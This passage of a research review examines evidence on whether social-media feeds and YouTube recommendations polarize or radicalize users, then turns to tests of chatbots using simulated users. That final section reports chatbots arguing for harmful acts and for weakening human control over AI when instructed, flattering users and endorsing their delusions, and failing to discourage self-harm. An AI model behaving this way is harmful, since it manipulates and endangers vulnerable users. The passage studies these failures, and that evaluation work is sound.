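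The change in political content was also fairly small. On a typical day, the treatment group saw 92 posts from like-minded sources and the control group saw 143. About 7% of what the median user saw was about politics. If that share applied to the 51-post difference, the treatment group saw three or four fewer like-minded political posts a day. The true number may be somewhat higher, because participants saw more politics than most users. However, they could also get as much political content as they liked from television, friends and other sites.

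### Meta's emergency changes

The control group in these experiments used Facebook's default feed, which was unusual in late 2020. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these measures.

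To estimate the effect of the measures, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on how often people viewed links to over a thousand news sites. Between the election on 3 November 2020 and early March 2021, the share of views that went to untrustworthy sites was about 24% lower than before. Guess and colleagues had reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one (equivalent to the chronological feed containing "over two-thirds more", as described above). Bagchi and colleagues argue that the temporary measures may have caused a considerable part of this difference, and that the result therefore doesn't show that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

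If the measures had lowered untrustworthy content by 24% throughout the experiment, a rough calculation suggests that without them the algorithmic feed would have contained only about 22% less of it than the chronological feed. But almost half of the experiment took place before the election, and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. The exact dates of most of the measures aren't public either, so nobody outside Meta can work out the correct figure.

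The objection is strongest against the finding about exposure. Its implications for the finding about attitudes are less clear. With its normal algorithm, Facebook would presumably have shown the control group more untrustworthy content. Switching to a chronological feed might then have made people less polarized, or it might still have made no difference. We can't know from this experiment, because it compared the chronological feed with the algorithm as it ran that autumn.

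The objection also applies less to the experiment on like-minded sources. Both groups in that experiment used the algorithmic feed, so the emergency measures presumably affected both. The election period was still unusual, but the comparison between the groups was fairer.

Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues don't think this is enough, because the feed used for comparison changed during the experiment. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), two of the academics who worked with Meta, later agreed in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* that companies have too much power over data, but rejected the charge that the project had let Meta control the coding of variables. In *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, their critics returned to the emergency measures and complained that none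 of the original publications explicitly mentioned them. Even if González-Bailón and Lazer are right about who controlled the variables, the question of how the emergency measures affected what the control group saw would remain.

### Changing the amount of hostility

Researchers have since found a way to change people's feeds without the platform's permission, using a browser extension that participants install to rearrange posts before they appear on the screen. Piccardi and colleagues used this method on X with 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. The extension moved these posts up for some participants and down for others.

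Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts became about two points warmer than the control group, and those who saw more became about two points colder. The effects did not detectably differ between Democrats and Republicans. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people with less hostile feeds also spent less time on X and gave fewer likes.

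Two points out of 100 is a small change for an individual, but affective polarization in the United States has grown by only about 0.6 points a year on average over the past few decades. The result is good evidence that posts on a real platform can change how people feel about their political opponents. It doesn't show how long the change lasts, or whether it would keep growing if people used the altered feed for longer.

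Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, using a browser extension to alter the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 election. They compared the platforms' usual rankings with five alternatives, which included promoting posts likely to appeal to both parties, demoting insults and outrage, and adding news from credible outlets. Across the five alternatives combined, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one was about 1.5 points smaller than in the control group. The effect on a broader index of affective polarization was 0.027 standard deviations.

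This is modest evidence for a small effect. The effect was statistically significant, but the researchers tested ten main outcomes, which increases the chance that at least one would be significant by luck. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants presumably still saw the normal feeds on their phones, which would make the effect smaller. The researchers found no change in empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

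### Switching the algorithm on and off

None of these experiments shows what happens when people start using a platform's own algorithm. Guess and colleagues could only remove it for people who already used it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues could test both starting and stopping because X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one.

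The table compares people who had to switch with people who started on the same feed and stayed there. The figures are differences in percentage points.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritized issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
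| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and none of those on the right are. On an index of all the questions about policies and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If switching it off had reversed this effect, the figures on the right would be about as large as those in the middle, but negative. The group that could have shown a reversal contained 3,759 people, over three times as many as the other group, so a small sample doesn't explain why none appeared.

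Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people followed explain the result. X's algorithm showed conservative posts and posts from political activists more often than the chronological feed did, and people who switched to the algorithm began following conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so these activists' posts would still appear after the algorithm was turned off. By the end of the experiment, posts from conservative accounts were 60% more common in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm than in those of people who had not.

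However, the two groups had chosen their original feeds themselves. People on the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. The researchers adjusted for such differences and got similar results, but they can't rule out differences in personality. For example, people who go to the trouble of choosing a feed may react differently when someone changes it. Random assignment makes the results in each column of the table reliable on their own, but differences between the columns could partly reflect differences between the people in the two groups.

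Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarization or on which party people identified with. The shift in opinions seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure.

### How a null result and a positive one can both be right

The main differences between the experiments are as follows:

| What the researchers changed | Duration | Result |
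|---|---|---|
| Slanted instead of balanced recommendations, YouTube-like site | 23 minutes on average | Little or no change in policy views |
| Chronological feed instead of algorithm, Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | No detectable change in polarization |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources, Facebook | 3 months | No detectable change in eight attitudes |
| Fewer or more hostile political posts, X | 10 days | Feelings towards the other party about 2 points warmer or colder |
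| Five alternative rankings, Facebook, X and Reddit | Up to 6 months | Party feelings about 1.5 points closer |
| Algorithm instead of chronological feed, X | 7 weeks | More conservative policy views, no change in affective polarization |
| Chronological feed instead of algorithm, X | 7 weeks | No detectable change |

What the researchers changed in the feed explains the pattern better than duration does, since ten days were enough on X and three months were not enough on Facebook. Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from like-minded sources, whether or not the posts were about politics. Uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% of what people saw to 2.81%, or by about one a day. Piccardi and colleagues moved only hostile political posts, and then asked how people felt about the other party. Hostility may affect those feelings even if the political sympathies of the people who post don't. A researcher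 quoted by Science Media Centre Spain made a similar point, but warned that participants' feeds were already full of politics and that the campaign was at its most heated.

Whether two studies agree can also depend on which outcome is compared. If Democrats and Republicans both move to the right by the same amount, their opinions change but the distance between them doesn't. Gauthier and colleagues found a shift in opinion on X but no change in affective polarization, so their result on affective polarization agrees with the one from Facebook and Instagram. Saying only that one team "found political effects" and the other didn't would hide this agreement.

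An experiment's starting point also matters, because if an algorithm's influence persists after someone stops using it, switching it off will have no visible effect, however strong that influence was. The null result of Guess and colleagues could mean that Facebook's algorithm never affected anyone's politics, or that it did so years earlier through the pages and groups people joined. The experiment on X makes the second possibility more plausible but does not show that it happened on Facebook, which has a different algorithm and much less political content.

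A null result can be the same size as a positive one. Stray and colleagues reported a significant effect of 0.027 standard deviations, while most of the estimates that Nyhan and colleagues counted as null were no larger than 0.03. Researchers call a result significant when it would be unlikely if there were no effect, which depends on the precision of the estimate as well as its size. The range of effects that a study rules out is therefore more informative than whether its result was significant. Nyhan and colleagues ruled out large average effects on their participants, and none of the later experiments found a large effect on affective polarization.

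Most of these outcomes also fall well short of radicalization. Someone can feel two points colder towards the other party, or worry more about inflation, without moving any closer to white nationalism. Researchers can't ethically try to turn participants into extremists, and a sample of a few thousand ordinary users will include very few people who are close to becoming extremists. The experiments show how feeds affect typical users' political attitudes, so they provide only indirect evidence about the rare people described in stories such as the Daily Beast's.

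All the experiments on real platforms also changed the feeds of only a small number of people. As Iyer notes, participants with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were algorithmic. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, people would have different posts to share, and politicians and publishers would have a reason to write different ones. Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would have a larger effect if everyone's feed changed, but an experiment that randomizes individual users can't test this.

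## Why the findings disagreed

Many of the findings about YouTube seem to contradict one another but could all be true of the same platform at once. This is easiest to see with an invented platform, where we know every number.

### One platform, four headlines

Suppose a video platform has 100,000 users who each watch 100 videos a month. Of these users, 1,000 are "seekers" who want extreme videos, and the rest are ordinary users who don't.

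| | Seekers | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Extreme share of their recommendations | 30% | 0.2% |
| Extreme videos each person watches in a month | 60 | 0.02 on average |
| Total extreme views in a month | 60,000 | 1,980 |

Suppose four research teams study the platform in the same month, and a sock-puppet account trained to watch like a seeker gets a seeker's recommendations, while an untrained one gets an ordinary user's.

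| What the team does | Result | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| Compares a trained puppet with an untrained one | 30% against 0.2%, or 150 times the extreme share | Algorithm feeds viewers extremism |
| Records what real people watch | Seekers supply 60,000 of 61,980 extreme views, or about 97% | Extremists find what they are looking for |
| Has a bot copy a seeker's history, then watch only recommended videos for a month | 30 extreme videos instead of 60 | Algorithm steers people away from extremism |
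| Looks only at ordinary users | 1,980 extreme views | Ordinary viewers stumble on extremists |

All four results are correct. The data from the study that recorded real viewing could support two opposite headlines. If each of the 1,980 views by ordinary users came from a different person, ordinary users would make up about two-thirds of the people who watched anything extreme that month, even though seekers accounted for 97% of the views.

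The bot's result also depends on which user the bot copies. A bot that copied an ordinary user and then followed recommendations would watch 0.2 extreme videos a month, ten times as many as the user. Unlike a bot with a fixed rule, ordinary users skip most of the extreme videos that the platform offers them.

If everyone followed recommendations blindly, seekers would watch 30,000 extreme videos a month and ordinary users 19,800. The total of 49,800 is about a fifth lower than the real total, so someone could fairly say the recommender has a moderating effect overall. But ordinary users, who make up 99% of all users, would be watching ten times as much extreme content as they really do.

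Horta Ribeiro and colleagues use the term "amplification paradox" for the puzzle of why an algorithm that favours extreme content doesn't drive people to watch it. Their simulation suggests that most users ignore extreme videos because few people find them appealing. This explanation doesn't depend on politics, and the researchers expect that the same could happen with videos about Japanese carpentry.

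### Shares of recommendations and shares of people

An ordinary user on the invented platform gets extreme recommendations 0.2% of the time, which sounds negligible. But people see many recommendations. If each one is independent of the others, the chance of seeing at least one extreme item among n recommendations is:

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.002)ⁿ

If 0.2% of recommendations to ordinary users are extremist, the chance of seeing at least one in 20 recommendations, roughly what one YouTube page showed participants in the real-user audits, is 3.9%. In 400 recommendations, or about twenty pages, it is about 55%. From the same rate, a company could announce that 99.8% of its recommendations to ordinary users are harmless, and a critic could announce that most ordinary users come across extremism within twenty pages.

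The calculation assumes that extreme recommendations are spread evenly over ordinary users. Suppose instead that 1% of these users get 20% extreme recommendations and everyone else gets none. The overall share is still 0.2%, but each user in that 1% sees about 80 extreme recommendations in 400. This looks much more like the pattern critics feared than a single stray video on most people's screens does, and the overall percentage can't distinguish between the two.

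In the audit by Haroon and colleagues, "problematic" channels never made up more than 2.5% of recommendations, yet 36.1% of the puppets encountered at least one. Similarly, a small share of a large audience can be many people. In the panel study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, people who mainly watched far-right channels made up about 0.05% of users, but the study estimated that 335,209 Americans watched at least some far-right content in an average month. The second figure is larger partly because it includes anyone who watched even once, but mostly because YouTube has so many users.

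### Seven causes of disagreement

Several teams have tried to explain the conflicting findings, and each has stressed a different cause. Haroon and colleagues stress the weaknesses of untrained puppets and viewing records, while Chandio and colleagues focus on how auditors set up their puppets. Hosseinmardi and colleagues stress the missing counterfactual, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues emphasize that audits leave out what users like. Each explanation fits some of the conflicts, but there are other causes.

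| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Link measured | Audits record what YouTube offers, panels record what people watch, and experiments with surveys record what people think afterwards |
| Comparison | Puppets with different histories, or a bot and the real user it copied |
| Population | A national panel, or a sample in which three-quarters of the viewing histories are far-right |
| Unit counted | 2.5% of recommendations, or 36.1% of puppets |
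| Definition of "extreme" | Incel videos only, or a list that also includes socialists and religious conservatives |
| Labels | One label for a whole channel, or a score for each video |
| Period | YouTube in early 2018, or YouTube in autumn 2020 |

Two studies of vaccine videos illustrate the first cause. According to Yesilada and Lewandowsky, one team reported in 2017 that watching anti-vaccine videos led to recommendations for more of them. Another reported in 2020 that YouTube recommended more pro-vaccine videos than anti-vaccine ones. These findings don't conflict, because YouTube could recommend mostly pro-vaccine videos overall and still recommend anti-vaccine videos to people already watching them. The reviewers suggest that YouTube may have improved between the studies, which is possible but not needed to explain the difference.

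In an audit, the researcher creates the simulated users, or puppets, and a small design choice can greatly change what they are recommended. When Chandio and colleagues started their puppets on a popular video, the recommendations included celebrity scandals involving Will Smith and Johnny Depp. When they started them on an obscure one, the recommendations were mostly news, with Fox News contributing the most. If two auditors had each picked one of these videos, one could have concluded that YouTube promotes celebrity gossip and the other that it promotes conservative news.

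Definitions can differ so much that two claims don't overlap. Yesilada and Lewandowsky define problematic content as content that violates YouTube's rules. YouTube's 2019 change targeted borderline content, which comes close to violating the rules but doesn't. Strictly speaking, YouTube could have stopped recommending all borderline videos without recommending any fewer problematic ones.

Haroon and colleagues criticize the usual practice of giving every video its channel's label, because a channel doesn't express the same politics in every video. Suppose a fifth of the videos on a channel labeled extreme are actually extreme, and people watch 100 of its videos chosen at random. A researcher who labels channels counts 100 extreme views, while one who labels videos counts about 20. If the viewers instead watched only the harmless videos, the right count would be zero.

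Their own audit used both kinds of label, which helps explain why the political slant of the recommended videos barely changed while the share from problematic channels doubled. A conspiracy channel with a politically mixed audience would raise that share without making the recommendations look more partisan.

Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same data. In their browser-extension study, Chen and colleagues found that YouTube recommended extremist videos mainly to people who already subscribed to such channels, and they presented this as a reason to doubt the rabbit-hole story. *Nuance in the YouTube Rabbit Hole*, a commentary on the study, quotes this finding but calls it "still concerning" because these viewers keep getting more of the same. Whether that counts against the recommender depends on what someone thinks it should do for a person who likes extremist videos.

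We can't tell how much of the overall disagreement each cause explains, because studies usually differ in several ways at once. Audits and panels always differ in both the link they study and the comparison they make, so these two differences probably account for the widest gaps in the findings.

### Did YouTube simply fix the problem in 2019?

A popular explanation attributes the disagreement entirely to YouTube's change to its recommendations in January 2019. On this account, critics were right about the system in 2018, and later researchers studied one that no longer had the problem, so both Tufekci and the later studies were correct.

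The best evidence that the change mattered comes from *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020). Chaslot is the former Google engineer whose work Tufekci had cited. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, a program opened the latest video from each of more than a thousand news and information channels, without logging in or keeping cookies, and collected the next 20 recommendations. The researchers kept the 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended most often each day. A classifier estimated whether each video promoted a conspiracy theory, based on its text and comments. When tested on videos that people had labelled, the classifier caught 86% of the conspiratorial ones, and 78% of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial.

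The conspiratorial share of recommendations peaked at almost 10% at the end of 2018, began to fall steadily in April 2019 and briefly reached 3% in early June. The researchers also weighted each recommendation by the views of the video it appeared beside, since more people see recommendations on popular videos. By this measure, the share peaked at about 6%, bottomed out in May and then climbed again. By the end of the study, it was only 40% lower than when YouTube announced the change.

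YouTube reported a 70% fall in the time people spent watching recommended borderline videos, while Faddoul and colleagues counted recommendations and found a 40% fall. Both figures could be right. If there were 40% fewer recommendations and each led to half as much viewing, watch time would fall by 70%. Both figures also depend on the starting point. The announcement came shortly after an unusual peak, so the share might have fallen somewhat without any change to the algorithm.

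The change also seems to have had effects outside YouTube. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (2020) examined links that people posted on Twitter and Reddit in the eight months around the announcement. People shared fewer and fewer of the conspiracy videos that YouTube had apparently stopped recommending. But on Reddit, they shared more videos from conspiracy-oriented channels overall. The study compared trends before and after the announcement, so other events during those months could have contributed.

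YouTube's recommendations therefore did change, at least for visitors with no history. But the 2019 change can explain the whole disagreement only if it also separates the studies that found radicalization from those that didn't, and it fails to do so in two ways.

One problem is that researchers have data from before the 2019 change. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' panel covers January 2016 to December 2019, so about three-quarters of it predates the change. It showed no drift towards far-right videos within sessions and no growth in the group that mainly watched them. Munger and Phillips also dated the fall in views of far-right videos to 2017.

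These two studies seem to disagree about the trend, because in the panel the far-right share of viewing time almost doubled between 2016 and 2019. But Munger and Phillips counted worldwide views on a short list of channels, while the panel recorded how long Americans watched on desktop computers. Viewing time can rise even as the audience shrinks if the remaining viewers watch for longer, and in the panel the median time spent on a far-right video rose from two minutes to three. The rise in viewing time is also some evidence against the idea that YouTube fixed the problem in 2019, although YouTube was targeting borderline videos rather than far-right channels.

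The panel can't show what YouTube recommended before 2019, because it recorded only the videos people watched. Suppose 2% of the recommendations to ordinary users on the invented platform used to be extreme, instead of 0.2%, but these users still watched only 0.02 extreme videos each a month. An audit would have found ten times as many extreme recommendations as today, but a panel would have found no difference in viewing. If these users had watched extreme videos in proportion to the recommendations, they would have watched them 19,800 times a month in total instead of 1,980, which a large panel could have detected. So the panel is evidence against a large effect on viewing before 2019, but Tufekci could still be right that YouTube used to recommend extreme videos far more often.

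Studies done after 2019 also disagree with one another. Faddoul and colleagues found few recommendations for conspiracy videos about 11 September, one of the topics YouTube had named in its announcement. Yet in March 2021, after the Kempelen Institute's puppets had watched 40 videos promoting such theories, 43% of the videos recommended to them did the same. The date can't explain this disagreement, because the worse result came later. The difference between a visitor with no history and a viewer devoted to the topic can explain it, and it also explains the gap between 0.2% and 30% on the invented platform.

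### Does YouTube lean left or right?

These differences do not explain every conflict. The clearest remaining one is over the direction of political bias. Haroon and colleagues found that YouTube's homepage favoured the right, even for puppets with centrist or evenly balanced histories. In Brown and colleagues' audit, recommendations moved both Democrats and Republicans towards moderately conservative videos. But Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023) reported the opposite in *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*.

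Ibrahim and colleagues ran 360 new accounts on mobile phones in December 2022 and early January 2023. Only 3% of the videos YouTube first recommended to new accounts were about news and politics. Of these, 51% were centrist, 42% were left-wing and 6% were right-wing. Each account then watched 30 videos from one political category and 30 from another, while the researchers recorded the homepage. Accounts with a far-right history watched an average of two far-left videos before far-left recommendations outnumbered far-right ones, while accounts with a far-left history watched 29 far-right videos before the opposite happened. The researchers repeated the test on the two extremes six months later and again found a stronger pull away from the far right than from the far left.

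The studies may disagree partly because the researchers defined "left" and "right" differently. Ibrahim and colleagues used channel labels from earlier research, which put late-night talk shows on the left. Haroon and colleagues used their Twitter-based score, whose midpoint depends on which well-known political accounts they included. A popular comedy clip could count as left-wing in one study and centrist in the other.

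It is also unclear what an unbiased recommender would show. Ibrahim and colleagues compared recommendations with the number of videos in each political category. In their data, centrist videos were more numerous than left-wing ones, but left-wing videos had the most views, so a recommender that simply favoured popular videos would appear to lean left. Popularity doesn't explain the result for the extremes, because far-right videos were more numerous and had more views than far-left ones.

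A more likely explanation for the extremes is that YouTube holds back borderline content, more of which is on the far right. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether misinformation could explain the asymmetry by comparing videos with headlines that fact-checkers had rated false. They found matches for about 0.05% of videos, with little difference between political categories, and concluded that it couldn't. But a video can be hateful or misleading without resembling a fact-checked headline, so the test could easily have missed most borderline content.

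Timing may also matter, since Haroon and colleagues had deposited their data by July 2022, about five months before the other experiment began. Researchers could find out how much of the conflict comes from the labels by scoring the same recommendations with both methods. If one method showed a lean to the left and the other to the right, the labels would be responsible. If both showed the same lean, the conflict would have to come from differences in the accounts, devices or dates.

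### Does YouTube amplify extreme content or moderate it?

The conflict over amplification is harder to resolve because the studies compare recommendations with different baselines. Haroon and colleagues compared later points in a trail with its start and found more problematic channels further along. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared bots with the real users they copied and found that the bots watched less partisan videos. Neither study used a YouTube without recommendations as its baseline; only a simulation like that of Horta Ribeiro and colleagues has included one.

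Even with a single baseline, the answer can differ between groups. The moderating effect came mainly from heavy viewers of partisan videos. A test on only 32 centrist histories could easily miss the tenfold increase in extreme videos that ordinary users on the invented platform see when they blindly follow recommendations. If 32 of these users watched 60 videos each, they would see about 0.4 extreme videos in total if they chose for themselves, and about 4 if they followed recommendations. Three or four extra videos out of 1,920 would hardly change an average partisan score.

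No independent study has measured what YouTube's users would watch without recommendations. YouTube could find out by turning recommendations off for a random group of users, preferably including new ones who have not yet subscribed to anything. Experiments that changed people's feeds on Facebook and X show that such a test is practical, but those platforms are too different from YouTube for the results to apply to it.

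### Where the seekers came from

The invented platform starts with 1,000 seekers, and nothing in the example explains how they came to want extreme videos. They may have arrived with their views already formed, as Munger and Phillips would expect, or the recommender may have changed their views.

Suppose recommendations turned ten ordinary users into seekers every month and no seeker lost interest. That is about one ordinary user in 10,000. The month's figures would change by about 1%, and probably none of the four teams would notice. But at that rate, the recommender could have produced all 1,000 seekers in a little over eight years. A panel would still show that seekers supply 97% of extreme views, and a bot that copied a seeker would still watch less extreme content than the seeker did.

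To detect such a slow effect, researchers would have to measure the views of a very large number of people before they began using the platform, randomly vary their recommendations, and follow these people for years. Nobody has done this for YouTube.

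## Testing chatbots with simulated users

A recommender chooses among items that other people have made, so researchers studying YouTube could label a few hundred channels and reuse the labels for every recommendation they collected. A chatbot can write new text each time, so someone has to judge each reply separately.

Chatbot users shape what they get far more than YouTube viewers do. A viewer picks from about 40 recommendations, while a chatbot user can type anything, and the reply depends on the wording and the conversation so far. Someone who asks whether a vaccine is safe may get a different answer from someone who asks what the manufacturer is hiding. This makes exposure and choice even harder to separate in a chat than on YouTube.

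On YouTube, independent creators made the far-right videos and the company's recommender distributed them, so people could argue about whether the creators or the recommender mattered more. A chatbot company both trains the model that writes the replies and runs the product that shows them to people, and it can change either one without telling anyone.

### How a simulated-user test works

A simulated user is the chatbot equivalent of a sock puppet, a language model or script that plays the human side of the conversation. The researcher writes an opening message and a persona, such as someone who has barely slept and thinks that advertisements are answering his thoughts. A program sends the message to the chatbot and passes the reply to the simulated user, which writes the next message, and so on for a fixed number of turns. Another language model, the grader, then reads the chatbot's replies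 and marks behaviours from a list, such as flattery or disagreement. The researcher averages the marks into a score.

The same persona can talk to many chatbots, so differences in the scores are meant to reflect differences between the chatbots. The comparison is less exact than in a YouTube audit, where every puppet could open the same seed video. A simulated user responds to what it reads, so two chatbots receive the same first message but different ones after that.

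The test measures what a chatbot writes to a certain kind of user. Like a sock puppet, a simulated user has no opinions to change, so the test can't measure persuasion. A researcher can ask the simulated user how strongly it now believes something, but the answer is only a language model's prediction of how a person would react. Measuring real changes in belief requires human participants.

### Will a chatbot argue for harmful beliefs?

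*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) avoided that problem by counting attempts at persuasion, whether or not they would succeed. Its test, the Attempt to Persuade Eval, has 600 topics, 100 in each of six categories. The categories are harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, weakening human control over AI, and topics that almost everyone would consider harmful, such as mass murder and human trafficking.

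For each topic, the researchers instructed a chatbot to persuade a simulated user of a statement. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user, whose belief in the statement was between 0 and 20 out of 100. The conversation lasted three rounds. GPT-4o also judged whether each of the chatbot's messages attempted to persuade, and a smaller model identified refusals.

All twelve models tested argued for the harmless statements every time. On the clearly harmful topics, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade the user in about 30% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in more than half. In one comparison, GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of 100 harmful topics but always refused when the user asked for help with the same acts. Its developers had apparently trained it to refuse to help with a crime, but not to refuse to persuade someone to commit one.

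The results soon changed. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts to persuade on the harmful topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Gemini's rate also depended on how much it was set to reason before answering. It was about 90% on the low setting and 25% on the high one, so a single percentage for the model could mislead.

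All these figures describe chatbots that had been told to persuade, and to argue "as if your life depends on it". They are relevant to cases where a propagandist sets up a chatbot to recruit people, but are of little use for judging what happens when someone asks an ordinary chatbot about politics, because no one has told that chatbot to persuade.

*Emergent Persuasion* (2025) describes a version of the test without the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, made no attempts to persuade on the clearly harmful topics in its first reply, even after the researchers altered its internal activity to make it act evil or sycophantic. The two tests used different models, so they don't show exactly how much the instruction matters. But the headlines "chatbots will argue for mass murder" and "chatbots don't argue for mass murder" could both be accurate, because the first would be about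 obedience and the second about unprompted behaviour.

### Conversations that reinforce delusions

Other tests measure whether a chatbot encourages beliefs the user already holds. In 2025, journalists reported on people who had developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots, some of whom were hospitalised. That summer, the AI researcher Sam Paech released Spiral-Bench, in which the model Kimi K2 plays the user in 30 conversations of 20 turns each. The opening messages cover topics such as conspiracy theories, mania and whether the chatbot is conscious. GPT-5 grades every reply for nine behaviours, including flattery, pushing back and treating a delusion as true. According to The Decoder, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 scored over 86 points, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4.

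*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes a test of eight models on 16 scenarios in which a user's delusions progress over 12 turns, 1,536 turns in total. All eight models tended to go along with the delusions instead of challenging them, based on a grader model's ratings.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, adapted Spiral-Bench to compare GPT-4o and GPT-5 more closely. The team included Paech and Zeynep Tufekci, whose 2018 essay had made the best-known case against YouTube. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns, using 14 of Paech's opening messages. Two research assistants graded every reply, and so did GPT-5. Each time a behaviour occurred, the grader gave it a strength from 1 to 3. The main measure was:

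average intensity = total strength of all marked behaviours / number of turns

If a reply contains one strong delusional claim and one mild compliment, its negative score is 3 + 1 = 4. In the ordinary ChatGPT product, the negative score averaged 7.40 per turn for GPT-4o and 2.26 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was clearly better, but its replies still contained more flattery than disagreement.

An average over a whole conversation can also hide when a behaviour occurs. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested seeking outside help at similar rates overall. GPT-4o did so most often around the fourth turn and less often later, while GPT-5 did so more often as the conversation went on. GPT-5's pattern is presumably safer for someone whose condition is getting worse.

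### How lifelike are the simulated users?

Spiral-Bench's persona is an open-minded "seeker" who trusts the chatbot, will follow it into delusional thinking, and is not allowed to end the conversation. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then reported being in an ambulance and arriving at hospital while still chatting, when a real person would presumably have stopped. A simulated user who can't leave may be useful for testing a chatbot's worst-case behavior, but not for estimating how often such conversations happen.

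The choice of persona can also change which chatbots look safe. In *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025), Tim Hua found that Claude 4 Sonnet did badly on Spiral-Bench but quite well with the personas in his own tests. He concluded that Claude was susceptible to the particular kind of character Spiral-Bench uses. This resembles the seed-video problem Chandio and colleagues found on YouTube.

Simulated users also tend to resemble one another. In three example conversations that Kowal and colleagues published in 2026, the user's first message begins with "I'm really uncomfortable with", followed by a tidy moral argument. Three examples are too few to show how common this is, but someone tempted by an extremist group would probably write something messier and less opposed to the idea. Paech instructs the model to write in lowercase, vary the length of its messages and avoid trying to sound impressive,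 apparently to prevent this kind of polish.

Basing a simulated user on a real person's writing can make it more lifelike. *AI Psychosis* (2026) built its simulated users from people's past Reddit posts because it had no real conversations between those people and chatbots. This makes the simulated users more varied in style and concerns. But Reddit posts are written to other people, so they don't show how someone would respond to a chatbot that keeps agreeing with them.

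The most direct way to avoid inventing a user is to reuse real conversations. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) obtained chat logs from 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm related to their chatbot use. They selected 589 stretches of conversation, mostly with GPT-4o. For each user message, they gave a newer model the conversation up to and including that message and graded its reply. They discarded the reply and continued with the original conversation.

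In the original conversations, 86.2% of replies showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion. The figure was 15.6% for GPT-5.4 and about 70% for a version of Grok 4.20. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same conversations, the figure was 50.3%.

Part of the fall from 86.2% to 50.3% would be expected even if the chatbot behaved the same in tests as in real life, because the researchers deliberately chose conversations that went badly. If a chatbot endorses a delusion half the time, and someone collects only the occasions when it did, a second attempt at those replies will endorse it only about half the time. The original GPT-4o may also have had access to memories of earlier chats or other instructions that the rerun lacked. Moore and colleagues mention both explanations, but their data can't separate them.

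Reusing a conversation has another drawback, which the counterfactual bots on YouTube shared. The user's tenth message was a response to the original chatbot's first nine replies. A better chatbot might have calmed the user at the second message, and then the user would never have written the tenth. DelusionEval therefore measures how a model behaves when it takes over a conversation that has already gone wrong, but not how often the model would have let the conversation reach that point.

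No study described here gave the same chatbots to real people and to simulated versions of those people, so the size of the error from using simulated users in any particular test is unknown. Moore and colleagues wanted to make such a comparison but found it too difficult to design. Kowal and colleagues cite several papers disputing that language models can stand in for human participants, including one arguing that the models flatten differences within identity groups.

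### How length and graders affect the score

Longer conversations can move scores in opposite directions. When Kowal and colleagues extended conversations to ten rounds, the chatbots attempted persuasion less often because the discussion drifted away from the original topic. In DelusionEval, longer histories made several harmful behaviours more common. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% after the researchers added 350 earlier messages. The first test measured whether a chatbot keeps following an instruction, and the second whether it keeps its judgement after a long, disturbing exchange. In both cases, a result from 20 turns may not apply after 200.

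Kowal and colleagues also checked how much their results depended on the other two models in the test. They kept GPT-4o as the chatbot and changed the simulated user and the grader. On the clearly harmful topics, the results in the first round were:

| Simulated user | Attempts, across five graders | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% to 65% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% to 74% | 19% |

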